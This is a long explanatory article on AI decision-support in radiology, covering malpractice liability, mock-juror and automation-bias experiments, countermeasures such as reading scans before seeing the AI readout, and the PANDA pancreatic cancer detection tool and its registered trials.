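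It makes sense to reserve the extra reader for disagreements that could cause serious harm, such as a suspected brain bleed in a patient about to receive a clot-dissolving drug. That reader would have to respond within minutes. For less serious findings, the radiologist could record a short reason for overruling the flag, such as "calcification, unchanged since 2023". In a lawsuit, that note would prove that the radiologist knew about the flag, but also that they considered it.

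The rule should be different when the radiologist sees an abnormality that the algorithm did not flag. The radiologist should report it without waiting for anyone to resolve the difference.

### Who is liable

To win a malpractice case, a patient must generally show that the doctor owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that US and German courts apply much the same test but differ in who evaluates the care. American lay juries choose between experts hired by each side, while German judges rely heavily on court-appointed experts.

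The radiologist is the most obvious defendant because the report is theirs. Mezrich, of the Yale School of Medicine, told Health Imaging that the law treats decision-support software as the radiologist's instrument rather than as a colleague. On that view, a wrong readout does not excuse the radiologist. Mezrich says patients may also have a claim against the radiologist's employer (vicarious liability) or against the maker of a defective product.

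How courts would divide the blame is unsettled. Aldhafeeri (2025), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, reviewed 38 articles and found that liability remained unresolved even when a radiologist relied on an FDA-cleared tool that missed an abnormality. Courts in the UK and Ireland had seemed reluctant to hold developers liable, according to *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*. Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall University, told the managed care journal AJMC (2026) that he expects software companies to be in a better position to protect themselves.

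When a hospital builds its own tool, there may be no company to share the blame. The hospital also decided to use the tool and employs or contracts with the radiologist, so a patient could challenge its testing of the software, its staffing and the reading itself. The EU's revised product liability directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It covers software and counts anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer, so a European hospital could face a product claim over its own algorithm.

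### What the radiology societies recommend

In their 2024 joint statement, the American College of Radiology, the Radiological Society of North America, and their counterparts in Canada, Europe, and Australia and New Zealand repeat an earlier position that ultimate responsibility for AI stays with its "human designers and operators", which includes developers as well as radiologists. Brady and colleagues write that if care falls below the accepted standard, liability may extend to the developer and to the institution that introduced the tool.

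The societies see AI mainly as a tool to help radiologists interpret images. They don't rule out autonomous use, but they warn that it carries higher risks and needs more monitoring. They point out that a radiologist with ties to a company selling AI may have a conflict of interest. The same conflict can arise with in-house tools when the people who assess the software hope to sell it.

Radiologists are divided about responsibility. In a European Society of Radiology survey that *Radiologist burnout* cites, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

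### What mock jurors decided

Most malpractice claims settle privately, so few verdicts show how juries treat radiologists who use AI. Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and colleagues have run two randomised experiments with members of the public acting as jurors.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the earlier study, which had more than 1,300 participants. Participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and another who missed an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly varied whether the case involved AI, whether the AI had caught the abnormality, and whether participants learned the AI's error rates.

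The later experiment, with 282 participants, used only the brain bleed case. Bernstein and colleagues describe it in *Nature Health* and in a preprint titled *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. A 50-year-old has sudden neurological symptoms, and the AI correctly flags the CT scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleeding. The patient then receives a clot-dissolving drug and suffers irreversible brain damage. Half of the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the flag, while the rest read that the radiologist had interpreted it both before and after.

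| Experiment | What participants read about the missed brain bleed | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | No mention of AI | Over 56% |
| 2025 | AI missed it too | 50% |
| 2025 | AI missed it too, with its error rate given | About 33% |
| 2025 | AI flagged it | Nearly 75% |
| 2026 | AI flagged it, and the radiologist read the scan once | 74.7% (106 of 142) |
| 2026 | AI flagged it, and the radiologist read the scan twice | 52.9% (74 of 140) |

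In the 2025 experiment, a correct flag increased support for the patient by nearly 20 percentage points compared with no AI. An AI that made the same mistake as the radiologist helped the defence much less, unless participants learned how often the software's all-clear results are wrong. Bernstein suggests that many people assume AI is always right and sympathise more with the radiologist when they learn that it isn't.

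The 2026 result supports having radiologists record an opinion before seeing the readout. Participants judged the radiologist who read twice less harshly, although both radiologists made the same mistake. The 52.9% is close to the figure without AI in the earlier experiment, so reading twice may remove most of the added blame for overruling a correct flag. This comparison is rough because the two experiments had different participants.

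The experiment cannot show why two readings helped. The radiologist who read the scan twice had formed an opinion without AI and had also looked at the images an extra time, and participants may have responded to either. Comparing this radiologist with one who read the scan twice after seeing the flag would separate the two explanations.

Participants in these experiments judged short written cases rather than sitting on a real jury. According to AJMC (2026), the later study cannot predict real outcomes, and nobody knows whether reading twice would reduce liability if the AI also missed the abnormality.

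The results could still influence radiologists. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both studies, argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that the legal risk of wrongly overruling AI discourages radiologists from disagreeing with it, which leads to follow-up tests that patients may not need. Radiologists may therefore seldom overrule an algorithm, even when their hospital gives them full authority to do so.

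### How an investigational label might change the duty of care

None of these experiments tested what jurors would think if they knew the AI was investigational. Tacconelli and colleagues' study comes closest to testing how jurors view unproven advice. It described a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation on a cancer patient's chemotherapy dose, and the patient was harmed in every version. The final analysis included 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, who rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a seven-point scale.

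When the AI recommended the standard dose, the Americans gave the doctor an average of 5.45 for accepting the advice and 4.74 for rejecting it. When it recommended a non-standard dose, the two ratings were statistically equivalent, at 5.16 and 5.03. The German groups showed the same broad pattern. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had earlier given the same scenarios to 2,000 American adults and reported similar results in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*

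This suggests that a doctor may have more freedom to reject AI advice when it departs from ordinary practice. But the software in the scenario was a routine hospital tool, and a chemotherapy dose is very different from a flag on an image. A brain bleed is an ordinary finding that a radiologist would look for on a CT scan anyway, even if an unproven algorithm raised the suspicion.

An investigational label could help a radiologist who is sued after overruling a flag. The duty of care depends on what a reasonably careful doctor would do with the knowledge available, and no professional standard requires doctors to follow software whose accuracy hasn't been established. The patient's lawyer could reply that the flag was correct, the images were open, and a second look would have taken a minute. The label offers little defence against that argument if the bleed was plainly visible.

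The label would probably weaken the defense of a radiologist who relied on the tool and missed something, because the hospital had warned that the software was unproven and the study plan may have required an independent reading. A lawyer could also ask why the hospital showed the radiologist the readout at all, whether the patient had consented, and whether anyone had monitored the errors. An IRB's approval would help the hospital show that it had acted carefully, but it would not determine whether the radiologist had.

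A judge or jury could reject any of these arguments. Courts don't have to follow mock jurors' answers, but those answers may have more influence on settlements, because lawyers and insurers have to estimate what a jury would do. For now, a hospital's strongest evidence is likely to be the radiologist's time-stamped opinion from before the readout, with a note of why the radiologist kept or changed it.

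## How often does a wrong readout mislead the radiologist?

In experiments, radiologists often make more mistakes when they see a wrong AI readout than when they read alone. They are especially likely to miss an abnormality that the software has missed. Yet in a Swedish breast screening trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists working with an authorised tool did at least as well as pairs of radiologists without one. Both results can be true because a good tool is seldom wrong and can help with the scans it reads correctly. An unproven tool may be wrong more often, and the hospital using it may not yet know how often.

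A false alarm is a flag on something harmless, and it may lead a radiologist to send a healthy patient for another scan or a biopsy. If a radiologist accepts a false all-clear, which is a readout that misses disease visible on the scan, they may send an ill patient home. A draft report can contain either error, and it can also anchor the radiologist, who starts from the draft and adjusts it too little. For example, a radiologist might correct a draft's sentence about fluid around the lungs but never check the ribs, which the draft describes as normal.

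As with Northwestern's drafts, only an unaided reading of the same scans can show which errors a readout caused.

### Experiments with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks. The suggested category was correct for the first 10 mammograms and deliberately wrong for 12 of the next 40.

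| Radiologists' experience | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group chose the wrong category for more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high.

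These figures overstate the harm from wrong suggestions if read as a before-and-after comparison. They compare mammograms that had correct suggestions with others that had wrong ones, so the gap includes any help from the correct suggestions. A wrong category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer, since neighbouring categories can lead to the same care.

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists looked at the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists had no AI results in the first session. In the other three, the researchers gave them invented AI results, which were right for 78 X-rays, false alarms for eight and false all-clears for four.

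For the four cancers that the supposed AI labeled normal, radiologists failed to recommend a CT in 2.7% of readings without AI and in 33.0% when they believed the AI result would stay in the patient's file. For the eight false alarms, the rate of unnecessary CT recommendations rose from 51.4% to 86.0%.

The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. The researchers analysed readings from only five radiologists, after excluding a sixth who had partly guessed the purpose of the experiment. Each session included four false all-clears, so the five radiologists together produced only 20 readings of those cases per session.

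When Bernstein and colleagues told radiologists that the AI results would be deleted, unnecessary CT recommendations fell from 86.0% to 80.5%. Missed cancers fell from 33.0% to 26.7%, but that difference was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that radiologists are less willing to contradict an AI result when the disagreement is recorded, and the mock-juror experiments give radiologists some reason for that caution. Even so, the promise of deletion removed only a small part of the effect of wrong AI results.

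### Errors from real software

Errors invented for a study may differ from those an algorithm actually makes. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) therefore used mammograms that a commercial tool had misread. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided and again six weeks later with the tool. The set included 14 cancers the tool had missed and 14 normal mammograms it had marked as suspicious.

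Another experiment with real errors, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine radiologists read 20 scans with and without AI, looking for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in the brain's arteries. On some scans, the software had marked a harmless variation in the arteries as an aneurysm.

| Experiment | Wrong readout | Errors without AI | Errors with AI |
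|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and colleagues | False all-clear, lung cancer | 2.7% | 20.7–33.0% |
| Taib and colleagues | False all-clear, breast cancer | 29% | 61% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | False alarm, lung cancer | 51.4% | 80.5–86.0% |
| Taib and colleagues | False alarm, breast cancer | 79% | 61% |
| Aneurysm experiment, inexperienced readers | False alarm | 37% | 77% |
| Aneurysm experiment, very experienced readers | False alarm | 37% | 37% |

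The figures from Taib and colleagues are medians. In the aneurysm experiment, an error means the reader did not rate the scan as unremarkable.

False all-clears worsened readers' performance in both experiments that tested them. The result from Taib and colleagues is especially troubling because the readers were experienced and the software's mistakes were real. Readers missed about twice as many of the cancers the software failed to flag when they used it as when they read without it.

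On the cancers the tool had missed, eye tracking showed that readers paused on 0.44 points a second with AI, compared with 0.47 without it. This fits with a less thorough search, but the difference is too small to explain the extra misses on its own. A reader can also look straight at a tumour and dismiss it because the software has not marked it.

The evidence on false alarms is mixed. In the mammography experiment, readers wrongly recalled fewer healthy women when the tool marked something on their scans. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such scan, on which the tool placed three marks with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the 10 readers wrongly marked an area without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them. In two of the three AI sessions in Bernstein and colleagues' study, radiologists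 saw only the word "Abnormal" or "Normal", which gave them no sign that a flag was doubtful.

The readers had also seen the mammograms before, so familiarity could explain some of the improvement, but it would not explain why they missed more cancers. False alarms took time to dismiss. According to AuntMinnie, median reading time rose from 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more.

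### Anchoring on a draft report

Few experiments have planted errors in whole draft reports. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) did so with 20 chest CT scans and three readers, two of them still in training. The researchers had GPT-4, a general language model, write drafts from the scans' original reports and add one to three errors to half of the drafts. Each reader edited a draft for some scans and a standard template for the others.

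With the drafts, the median reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds. An independent radiologist found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per report with a draft and 0.38 with the template, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is mildly encouraging, but only 30 reports began from a draft, too few to rule out a serious increase in errors when the draft was faulty. Four of the authors worked part-time for a2z Radiology AI, which sells report-drafting software.

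The comparison provides little evidence about anchoring in any case, because the standard template could anchor readers too. It described every organ as normal and so left out every abnormality on the scan. The platform also highlighted abnormal findings in the drafts, which would help a reader notice an invented finding but not an omitted one.

In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues tracked the eye movements of eight junior readers, including two medical students. Each read 35 bedside chest X-rays in three ways: writing free text, filling in a form, and editing a form that AI had already completed. The researchers told the readers that the AI was a work in progress and might make mistakes, much as a hospital would with an investigational tool.

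| Method | Agreement with six experts (1 = perfect) | Time per X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 0.58 | 88 seconds |
| Empty form | 0.60 | 37 seconds |
| Form completed by AI | 0.71 | 25 seconds |
| AI alone | 0.81 | Not applicable |

Khoobi and colleagues take the gap between the last two scores as a sign that readers examined the AI's suggestions critically. But the AI's answers matched the experts' more closely before readers edited them, so the edits made the reports less accurate on balance. Readers must have rejected many correct suggestions. Brady and colleagues call this tendency algorithmic aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

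Readers' eyes made about half as many jumps across the X-ray with a form completed by AI as with free text. An empty form had much the same effect, and the eye-tracking results for the two forms did not differ significantly. The form itself may therefore have changed how readers searched more than the AI did. Khoobi and colleagues did not plant any errors, so they could not measure how often readers left a wrong entry uncorrected.

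Real AI drafts contain errors fairly often. The systematic review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large chest X-ray study in which reviewers judged that 18.5% of AI reports had missed a finding, compared with 17.8% of radiologists' reports. Although these rates are similar, an AI draft could still mislead a radiologist who would otherwise have caught the finding it missed.

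AI can also change the recommendation at the end of a report without changing the findings. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents saw wrong estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the right BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. A hospital that audits only the findings would miss these errors.

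### Why AI helps some radiologists and not others

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed 140 radiologists' readings of chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists estimated the probability of each of 15 abnormalities on a scale from 0 to 100, with and without an AI prediction. The researchers measured how far each estimate was from the reference answer.

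AI predictions within 20 points of the reference improved the radiologists' estimates by an average of 0.7 points, while predictions more than 80 points off worsened them by 16.8 points. Only 371 assessments involved errors that large, compared with more than 176,000 in the most accurate group, so the harm would be hidden in an average across all scans.

Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging, familiarity with AI and accuracy without AI did not reliably predict which radiologists benefited. Dratsch and colleagues found that experience gave some protection, but the two teams measured different things. An experienced radiologist may lose less from wrong advice and also gain less from right advice, which would leave little difference overall. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that senior radiologists can safely use a tool it considers too risky for junior ones.

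In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, several of the same researchers (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient's background did. They attribute the lack of improvement from AI to radiologists mistakenly giving its predictions too little weight and treating them as independent of their own readings.

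Radiologists who treat the AI's judgement as independent of their own can become overconfident, because both judgements come from the same image. If a faint shadow looks like pneumonia to the radiologist and also produces a high AI score, the radiologist may feel doubly sure, although the score adds little beyond the shadow. A radiologist can therefore give AI too little weight in general and still gain false confidence from it when both are wrong.

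In an earlier version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, a scan should usually go to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. A hospital can't responsibly leave diagnosis to an unproven tool, so by this argument it should generally hide the readouts from radiologists.

### Screening trials with an authorised tool

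The strongest evidence for AI support comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the trial assigned women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. The AI sorted mammograms by whether they needed one reader or two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

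The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a screening that did not find them and the next one. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 women compared with 93. The trial was designed to establish that AI support was not meaningfully worse, so the lower number doesn't prove that AI support prevented interval cancers.

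Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, and sensitivity was significantly higher with AI, according to epocrates. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that earlier results from the trial showed 29% more cancers detected and 44% less reading work for radiologists.

MASAI measured the overall results of screening with AI, including the scans on which AI helped. Some radiologists may have missed cancers because the tool gave a false all-clear, while others found cancers they would have overlooked alone. For the women in the trial, the benefits outweighed the harms. Most screening mammograms are normal, so an all-clear from a reasonably accurate tool is nearly always right.

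In a smaller eye-tracking study, twelve radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. They were more accurate with AI, with no evidence of a difference in reading time, according to Healthcare in Europe's *An additional set of eyes*. RSNA (2025) says the AI helped them focus more on suspicious areas. This is compatible with the findings of Taib and colleagues, who deliberately chose many scans on which the software failed. Directing a reader's attention helps if the software has found the cancer, but can do harm if it has not.

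MASAI is good evidence for one established tool in an organised screening programme, but these benefits do not extend to every tool or type of scan. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of AI for three-dimensional mammography, found no significant improvement when either junior or senior radiologists used AI.

### From the laboratory to a hospital

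Studies that plant many wrong readouts inflate the total number of mistakes, but not necessarily the share of wrong readouts that radiologists follow. Dratsch and colleagues gave wrong suggestions for 30% of the mammograms in their main set, and nearly half of the scans in Taib and colleagues' set had wrong readouts. Few hospitals would knowingly keep a tool that erred so often. Such frequent errors could even reduce the share that radiologists follow, because readers who notice them may become suspicious of the tool.

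Other features of the experiments could make radiologists easier to mislead. Dratsch and colleagues first showed radiologists 10 correct suggestions, which encouraged trust. Researchers can also choose errors that are hard to spot, whereas a real algorithm sometimes marks something obviously harmless. Bernstein and colleagues gave radiologists no patient histories, and a history can help them recognise a wrong readout.

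A list with many cancers also changes how radiologists read. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, breast radiologists reading such a list without AI detected 81% of cancers, compared with 61% in the original screening of the same women, but they raised far more false alarms. With AI, they detected fewer cancers (75%) and raised fewer false alarms. Unaided results in an experiment can therefore be quite different from those in daily work.

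Experiments may also understate the risk. Participants know that researchers will check their answers, and Bernstein and colleagues note that their radiologists were probably less tired than during a clinical shift. In a hospital, a tool may be right for weeks before it makes a serious mistake, and by then the radiologist may have stopped checking it carefully.

An unproven tool can go wrong in more ways at a new site. The hospital's scanners and settings may produce images unlike the tool's training data, and its patients may be older, sicker or more likely to have had surgery. If the disease is rarer there, a larger share of the tool's flags will be false, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A tool that the hospital trained on its own scans avoids some of these problems, but replacing a scanner could bring them back.

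In an editorial on the study by Taib and colleagues, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warns that experienced radiologists who are used to a reliable tool might overlook a change in its performance after a software update (reported in Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). A radiologist who has just moved from a reliable authorised tool to an investigational one could trust the new tool just as much.

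### How the tool's error rate changes the result

In this invented example, the same radiologists can benefit from one tool and be harmed by another. Without AI, they make errors on 8% of scans. With AI, they make errors on 4% of scans when the readout is right and 40% when it is wrong.

| Per 1,000 scans | Readout wrong in 5% | Readout wrong in 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with a right readout | 950 | 850 |
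| Radiologists' errors on those scans | 38 | 34 |
| Scans with a wrong readout | 50 | 150 |
| Radiologists' errors on those scans | 20 | 60 |
| **Total errors with AI** | **58** | **94** |
| Total errors without AI | 80 | 80 |

The radiologists are equally easy to mislead with either tool, but the more accurate tool prevents 22 errors per 1,000 scans, while the less accurate one adds 14. With these figures, AI stops helping once its readouts are wrong in about 11% of scans. A hospital that does not know its tool's local error rate cannot tell whether the tool is helping.

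If radiologists were harder to mislead, and made errors on 20% of wrong readouts instead of 40%, the less accurate tool would lead to 64 errors per 1,000 scans, fewer than without AI.

The example simplifies by counting all errors equally. A tool that prevented 30 unnecessary follow-up scans but caused eight missed cancers would also reduce the total by 22, and few patients would call that an improvement. The example also doesn't separate errors the readout caused from those the radiologists would have made anyway. Some scans are hard for both people and software, so part of the 40% would remain if the hospital switched the tool off.

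### How well the countermeasures work

#### Reading first

The direct evidence suggests that wrong readouts mislead radiologists almost as often when they record an opinion before seeing the readout. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When radiologists saw the AI's recommendation first, they followed a wrong one in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When they gave their own opinion first, they changed a correct answer to match the wrong recommendation in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

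Wrong advice had a smaller effect in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, where participants interpreted X-rays before seeing the AI's answer. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, with a drop of 9.6 points among students. No group saw the AI's answer first, so these figures can't show whether the order helped.

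Reading the scan before seeing the AI readout may help radiologists most when the study plan lets them use the readout to add findings but not to remove them. That rule prevents a false all-clear from erasing a cancer the radiologist has already recorded.

#### Explanations

Pesapane's team found that radiologists followed wrong recommendations less often when they saw heatmaps, coloured overlays that show which parts of an image most influenced the algorithm. They did so in 17.8% of readings when the AI came first and 17.2% when it came second, about half the earlier rates. The least experienced readers improved the most.

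This result needs confirmation. The heatmap session came last, after radiologists had already read the mammograms twice. The researchers had also planted the errors by changing the AI's recommendations, so if the heatmaps still reflected the algorithm's original analysis, they could have exposed those errors. When an algorithm makes a real mistake, its heatmap may highlight the wrong area as convincingly as the right one.

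AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that systematically biased AI reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. Adding explanations raised accuracy to 63.9%, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

Bernstein and colleagues tried a simpler aid, a box around the suspicious area whenever the AI called an X-ray abnormal. The share of cancers that radiologists missed after a false all-clear fell from 33.0% to 20.7%, even though those X-rays had no box. The researchers suggest that the boxes saved effort on flagged X-rays and left radiologists more attention for the rest. The session with boxes always came last, so practice may have contributed. The miss rate was still far above the 2.7% without AI.

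#### Confidence displays

A probability gives radiologists more information than a flag alone, and the low scores in the mammography experiment may have helped readers dismiss false alarms. But the radiologists in Yu and colleagues' study also saw probabilities, and large AI errors still misled them. A score helps only if the algorithm tends to give less extreme scores when it is wrong. If it gives an obvious cancer a 2% probability, the low score makes the wrong result more convincing.

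A hospital should therefore check the scores against its own patients' diagnoses before showing them to radiologists. If one in 10 patients with a score of 10% has the disease, radiologists can reasonably interpret that score as a 10% chance of disease. Without that check, a precise percentage from an investigational tool could lead radiologists to trust it without good reason.

#### Training

The radiologists in Yu and colleagues' study were trained on the AI system and saw examples of its predictions before they started, but its largest errors still misled them. The training may have reduced the harm, but the study had no untrained group for comparison. False all-clears also misled the screening readers, despite their long clinical experience.

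Pesapane's team recommends more specific training on the algorithm's common mistakes and on cases where radiologists and AI disagreed. This is sensible, particularly for junior radiologists, but none of these experiments tested it. Such training would be hard to provide for a new tool, because the hospital may not yet know its common mistakes. Scans from shadow mode could supply examples.

#### Planted test cases

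A hospital could also add old scans with known diagnoses and deliberately wrong readouts to the worklist, then record how often radiologists catch the errors. This would measure their vigilance during normal work, which laboratory experiments cannot do. It might also keep them alert, because they would know that any readout could be a test.

None of the experiments above tested this approach. Clauser's proposal is the closest. She recommends that each institution regularly evaluate its AI on a separate set of scans that represents its own patients. That would detect a decline in the algorithm's accuracy, but not in how carefully radiologists check its readings.

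Planted cases have drawbacks too. They take time away from real patients, and radiologists may resent hidden tests. The hospital would also have to keep the false reports out of patients' records and stop any urgent calls to the patients' doctors. It could begin with a few cases a month, mostly false all-clears, and tell radiologists in advance that the tests will happen but not when.

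## What happens when the algorithm finds something nobody was looking for?

A hospital that runs an algorithm on every suitable scan will find disease in some patients who came for another reason and raise false alarms about others. In Ningbo, China, a tool that looks for pancreatic cancer produced about 1,400 alerts from more than 180,000 CT scans. Doctors decided that about 300 of the alerts needed follow-up, and they diagnosed about two dozen cancers. These results are promising, but they don't show that patients lived longer. The hospital also did not have enough staff to contact everyone it wanted to see.

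### Why routine scans produce surprises

A CT scan shows more of the body than the doctor asked about. A chest CT for lung disease, for example, often includes part or all of the pancreas. The radiologist mainly tries to answer the doctor's question, while the algorithm runs the same search on every scan.

Wang describes one case in *AI technology PANDA is helping doctors find deadly tumours in China* (New York Times, early 2026). Qiu Sijun, a 57-year-old retired bricklayer, had a CT scan at a routine diabetes check-up. Three days later, the head of the hospital's pancreatic department phoned and asked him to come back. The AI tool PANDA had flagged his scan. He had a tumour, and a surgeon removed it.

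Such a search produces false alarms, which are a particular problem when the disease is rare. *改写着『生死簿』* (郜 and 张, 2026), an article in Shanghai's Xinmin Evening News, reports a calculation by Jin Gang, a pancreatic surgeon who worked on the tool. If an algorithm found every pancreatic cancer and had a specificity of 99%, then among 100,000 people it would flag the 12 who have cancer and nearly 1,000 who don't.

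The problem grows when one program checks for many diseases. 中国新闻网's *中国团队研发医疗影像模型 可一次性识别146种腹部病症* (2026) reports that Alibaba's research arm and its partners built a model that checks a single CT scan for 146 abdominal conditions. If a model like this had a specificity of 99.9% for each condition, and its errors were independent, about 14% of people with none of the conditions would get at least one false alarm. Real errors probably cluster in the same scans, which would lower that share.

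Radiologists have guidelines for many incidental findings, such as when to repeat the scan for a small lung nodule. They have no such guidance for an alert from an unproven tool, because nobody yet knows how often it is right in patients like these. The radiologist may also see nothing at the marked spot. Kai Cao, the radiologist who led the main study of the Ningbo tool, told 郜 and 张 that in such cases it is the radiologist who feels great anxiety, over whether to call the patient. Calling may frighten a healthy person and lead to invasive tests, but if the radiologist doesn't call, a curable cancer may grow while the hospital holds a record of the alert.

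### How PANDA learned to read scans without dye

Doctors usually look for pancreatic tumours on CT scans taken after an injection of contrast dye, which makes tumours stand out. Contrast CT is too burdensome for screening healthy people, and on a scan without dye an early tumour is very hard to see. The poor visibility also made it hard to train an algorithm, because radiologists could not reliably outline tumours on the training images.

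Cao, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning*, got around this by using patients who had had both kinds of scan. A radiologist outlined each tumour on the contrast scan, then software aligned the two scans and copied the outline to the non-contrast one. The team trained PANDA ("pancreatic cancer detection with artificial intelligence") on 3,208 patients from one centre in Shanghai. Surgery had confirmed their diagnoses, or two years of follow-up had shown no pancreatic disease.

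PANDA locates the pancreas, looks for any lesion (an abnormal area), and then estimates what type of lesion it is. Possible types include pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma, the most common and deadliest pancreatic cancer, and several cysts and less aggressive tumours. The researchers set the lesion-detection stage to a specificity of 99% on the training data.

In a test on 291 scans taken without contrast dye, PANDA identified 92.6% of ductal adenocarcinomas, about 34 percentage points more than the average of 33 readers. When the readers reread the scans with PANDA's output at least a month later, their average rose by 20.5 points, to about 79%. They still missed cancers that PANDA had found, presumably because they could not see them or did not trust the output. A hospital that lets radiologists dismiss any alert will miss some of the cancers its algorithm finds, for the same reasons.

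### What the accuracy figures mean

| Patients tested | Number | Sensitivity for any lesion | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Shanghai centre | 291 | 94.9% | 100% |
| Nine other centres | 5,337 | 93.3% | 98.8% |
| Patients with chest CT | 492 | 86.0% | 98.9% |
| Consecutive patients in ordinary care | 16,420 | 84.6% | 99.0% |

The consecutive patients are the best guide to routine use, because the other groups contained many patients with confirmed lesions. PANDA's sensitivity was lower in this group, but the drop is less worrying because 25 of the 28 lesions it missed were benign cysts, and it found 95.5% of the ductal adenocarcinomas.

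Reports about PANDA usually quote a sensitivity of 92.9% and a specificity of 99.9%, both from the summary of the paper by Cao and colleagues. The 99.9% is for an upgraded version, PANDA Plus, which the team tested on another 4,110 patients. That figure also excludes false alarms that turned out to be other disease in or near the pancreas. Excluding them is reasonable, since a radiologist would want to know about such disease, but the doctor still has to deal with the alert.

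PANDA's reports of ductal adenocarcinoma in the larger group were correct 56% of the time, but this cancer was about 20 times as common there as in the general adult population. Cao and colleagues estimate that only about 10% of such reports would be correct in the general population, even with PANDA Plus. They note that the figure for screening mammography is lower, at 4.4%. The comparison is reasonable but incomplete, because a suspicious finding in the pancreas is harder to investigate than one in the breast.

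### The trial records

Several registered studies involve PANDA, and their records differ so much in size and dates that it is easy to mix them up.

| Study | Planned participants | Dates | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhejiang University, older record | 1,000,000 | November 2024 to October 2026 | Radiologists combine the readout with their own reading |
| Zhejiang University, newer record | 100,000 | November 2025 to August 2027 | Doctors recall patients whose lesions had no follow-up |
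| Zhejiang University, separate study | 200,000 | Not yet recruiting | Survival after diagnosis |
| Changhai Hospital, Shanghai | 5,000 | From August 2024 | Two radiologists review alerts |
| Changhai Hospital, low-dose CT | 400,000 | 104 weeks | Observation of a screening programme |

The top two rows appear to be versions of the same registration. *Research of the Application of Pancreatic Cancer Screening Artificial Intelligence Model* (2024) describes the original plan to randomly assign radiologists at three hospitals to work with or without PANDA Plus. According to BiotechHunter's copy of the record, the radiologists would receive the tool's category (ductal adenocarcinoma, another lesion or normal) alongside their initial assessment and use both to write the final report.

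The trial-tracking site Syfrah (2024) has the newer version, which the sponsor last updated in March 2026. It covers one hospital in Hangzhou, uses another upgrade called PANDA Pro, and has no comparison group. Doctors recall a patient if the tool reports ductal adenocarcinoma and the radiology report mentions no lesion, or if the report mentions a finding that nobody acted on.

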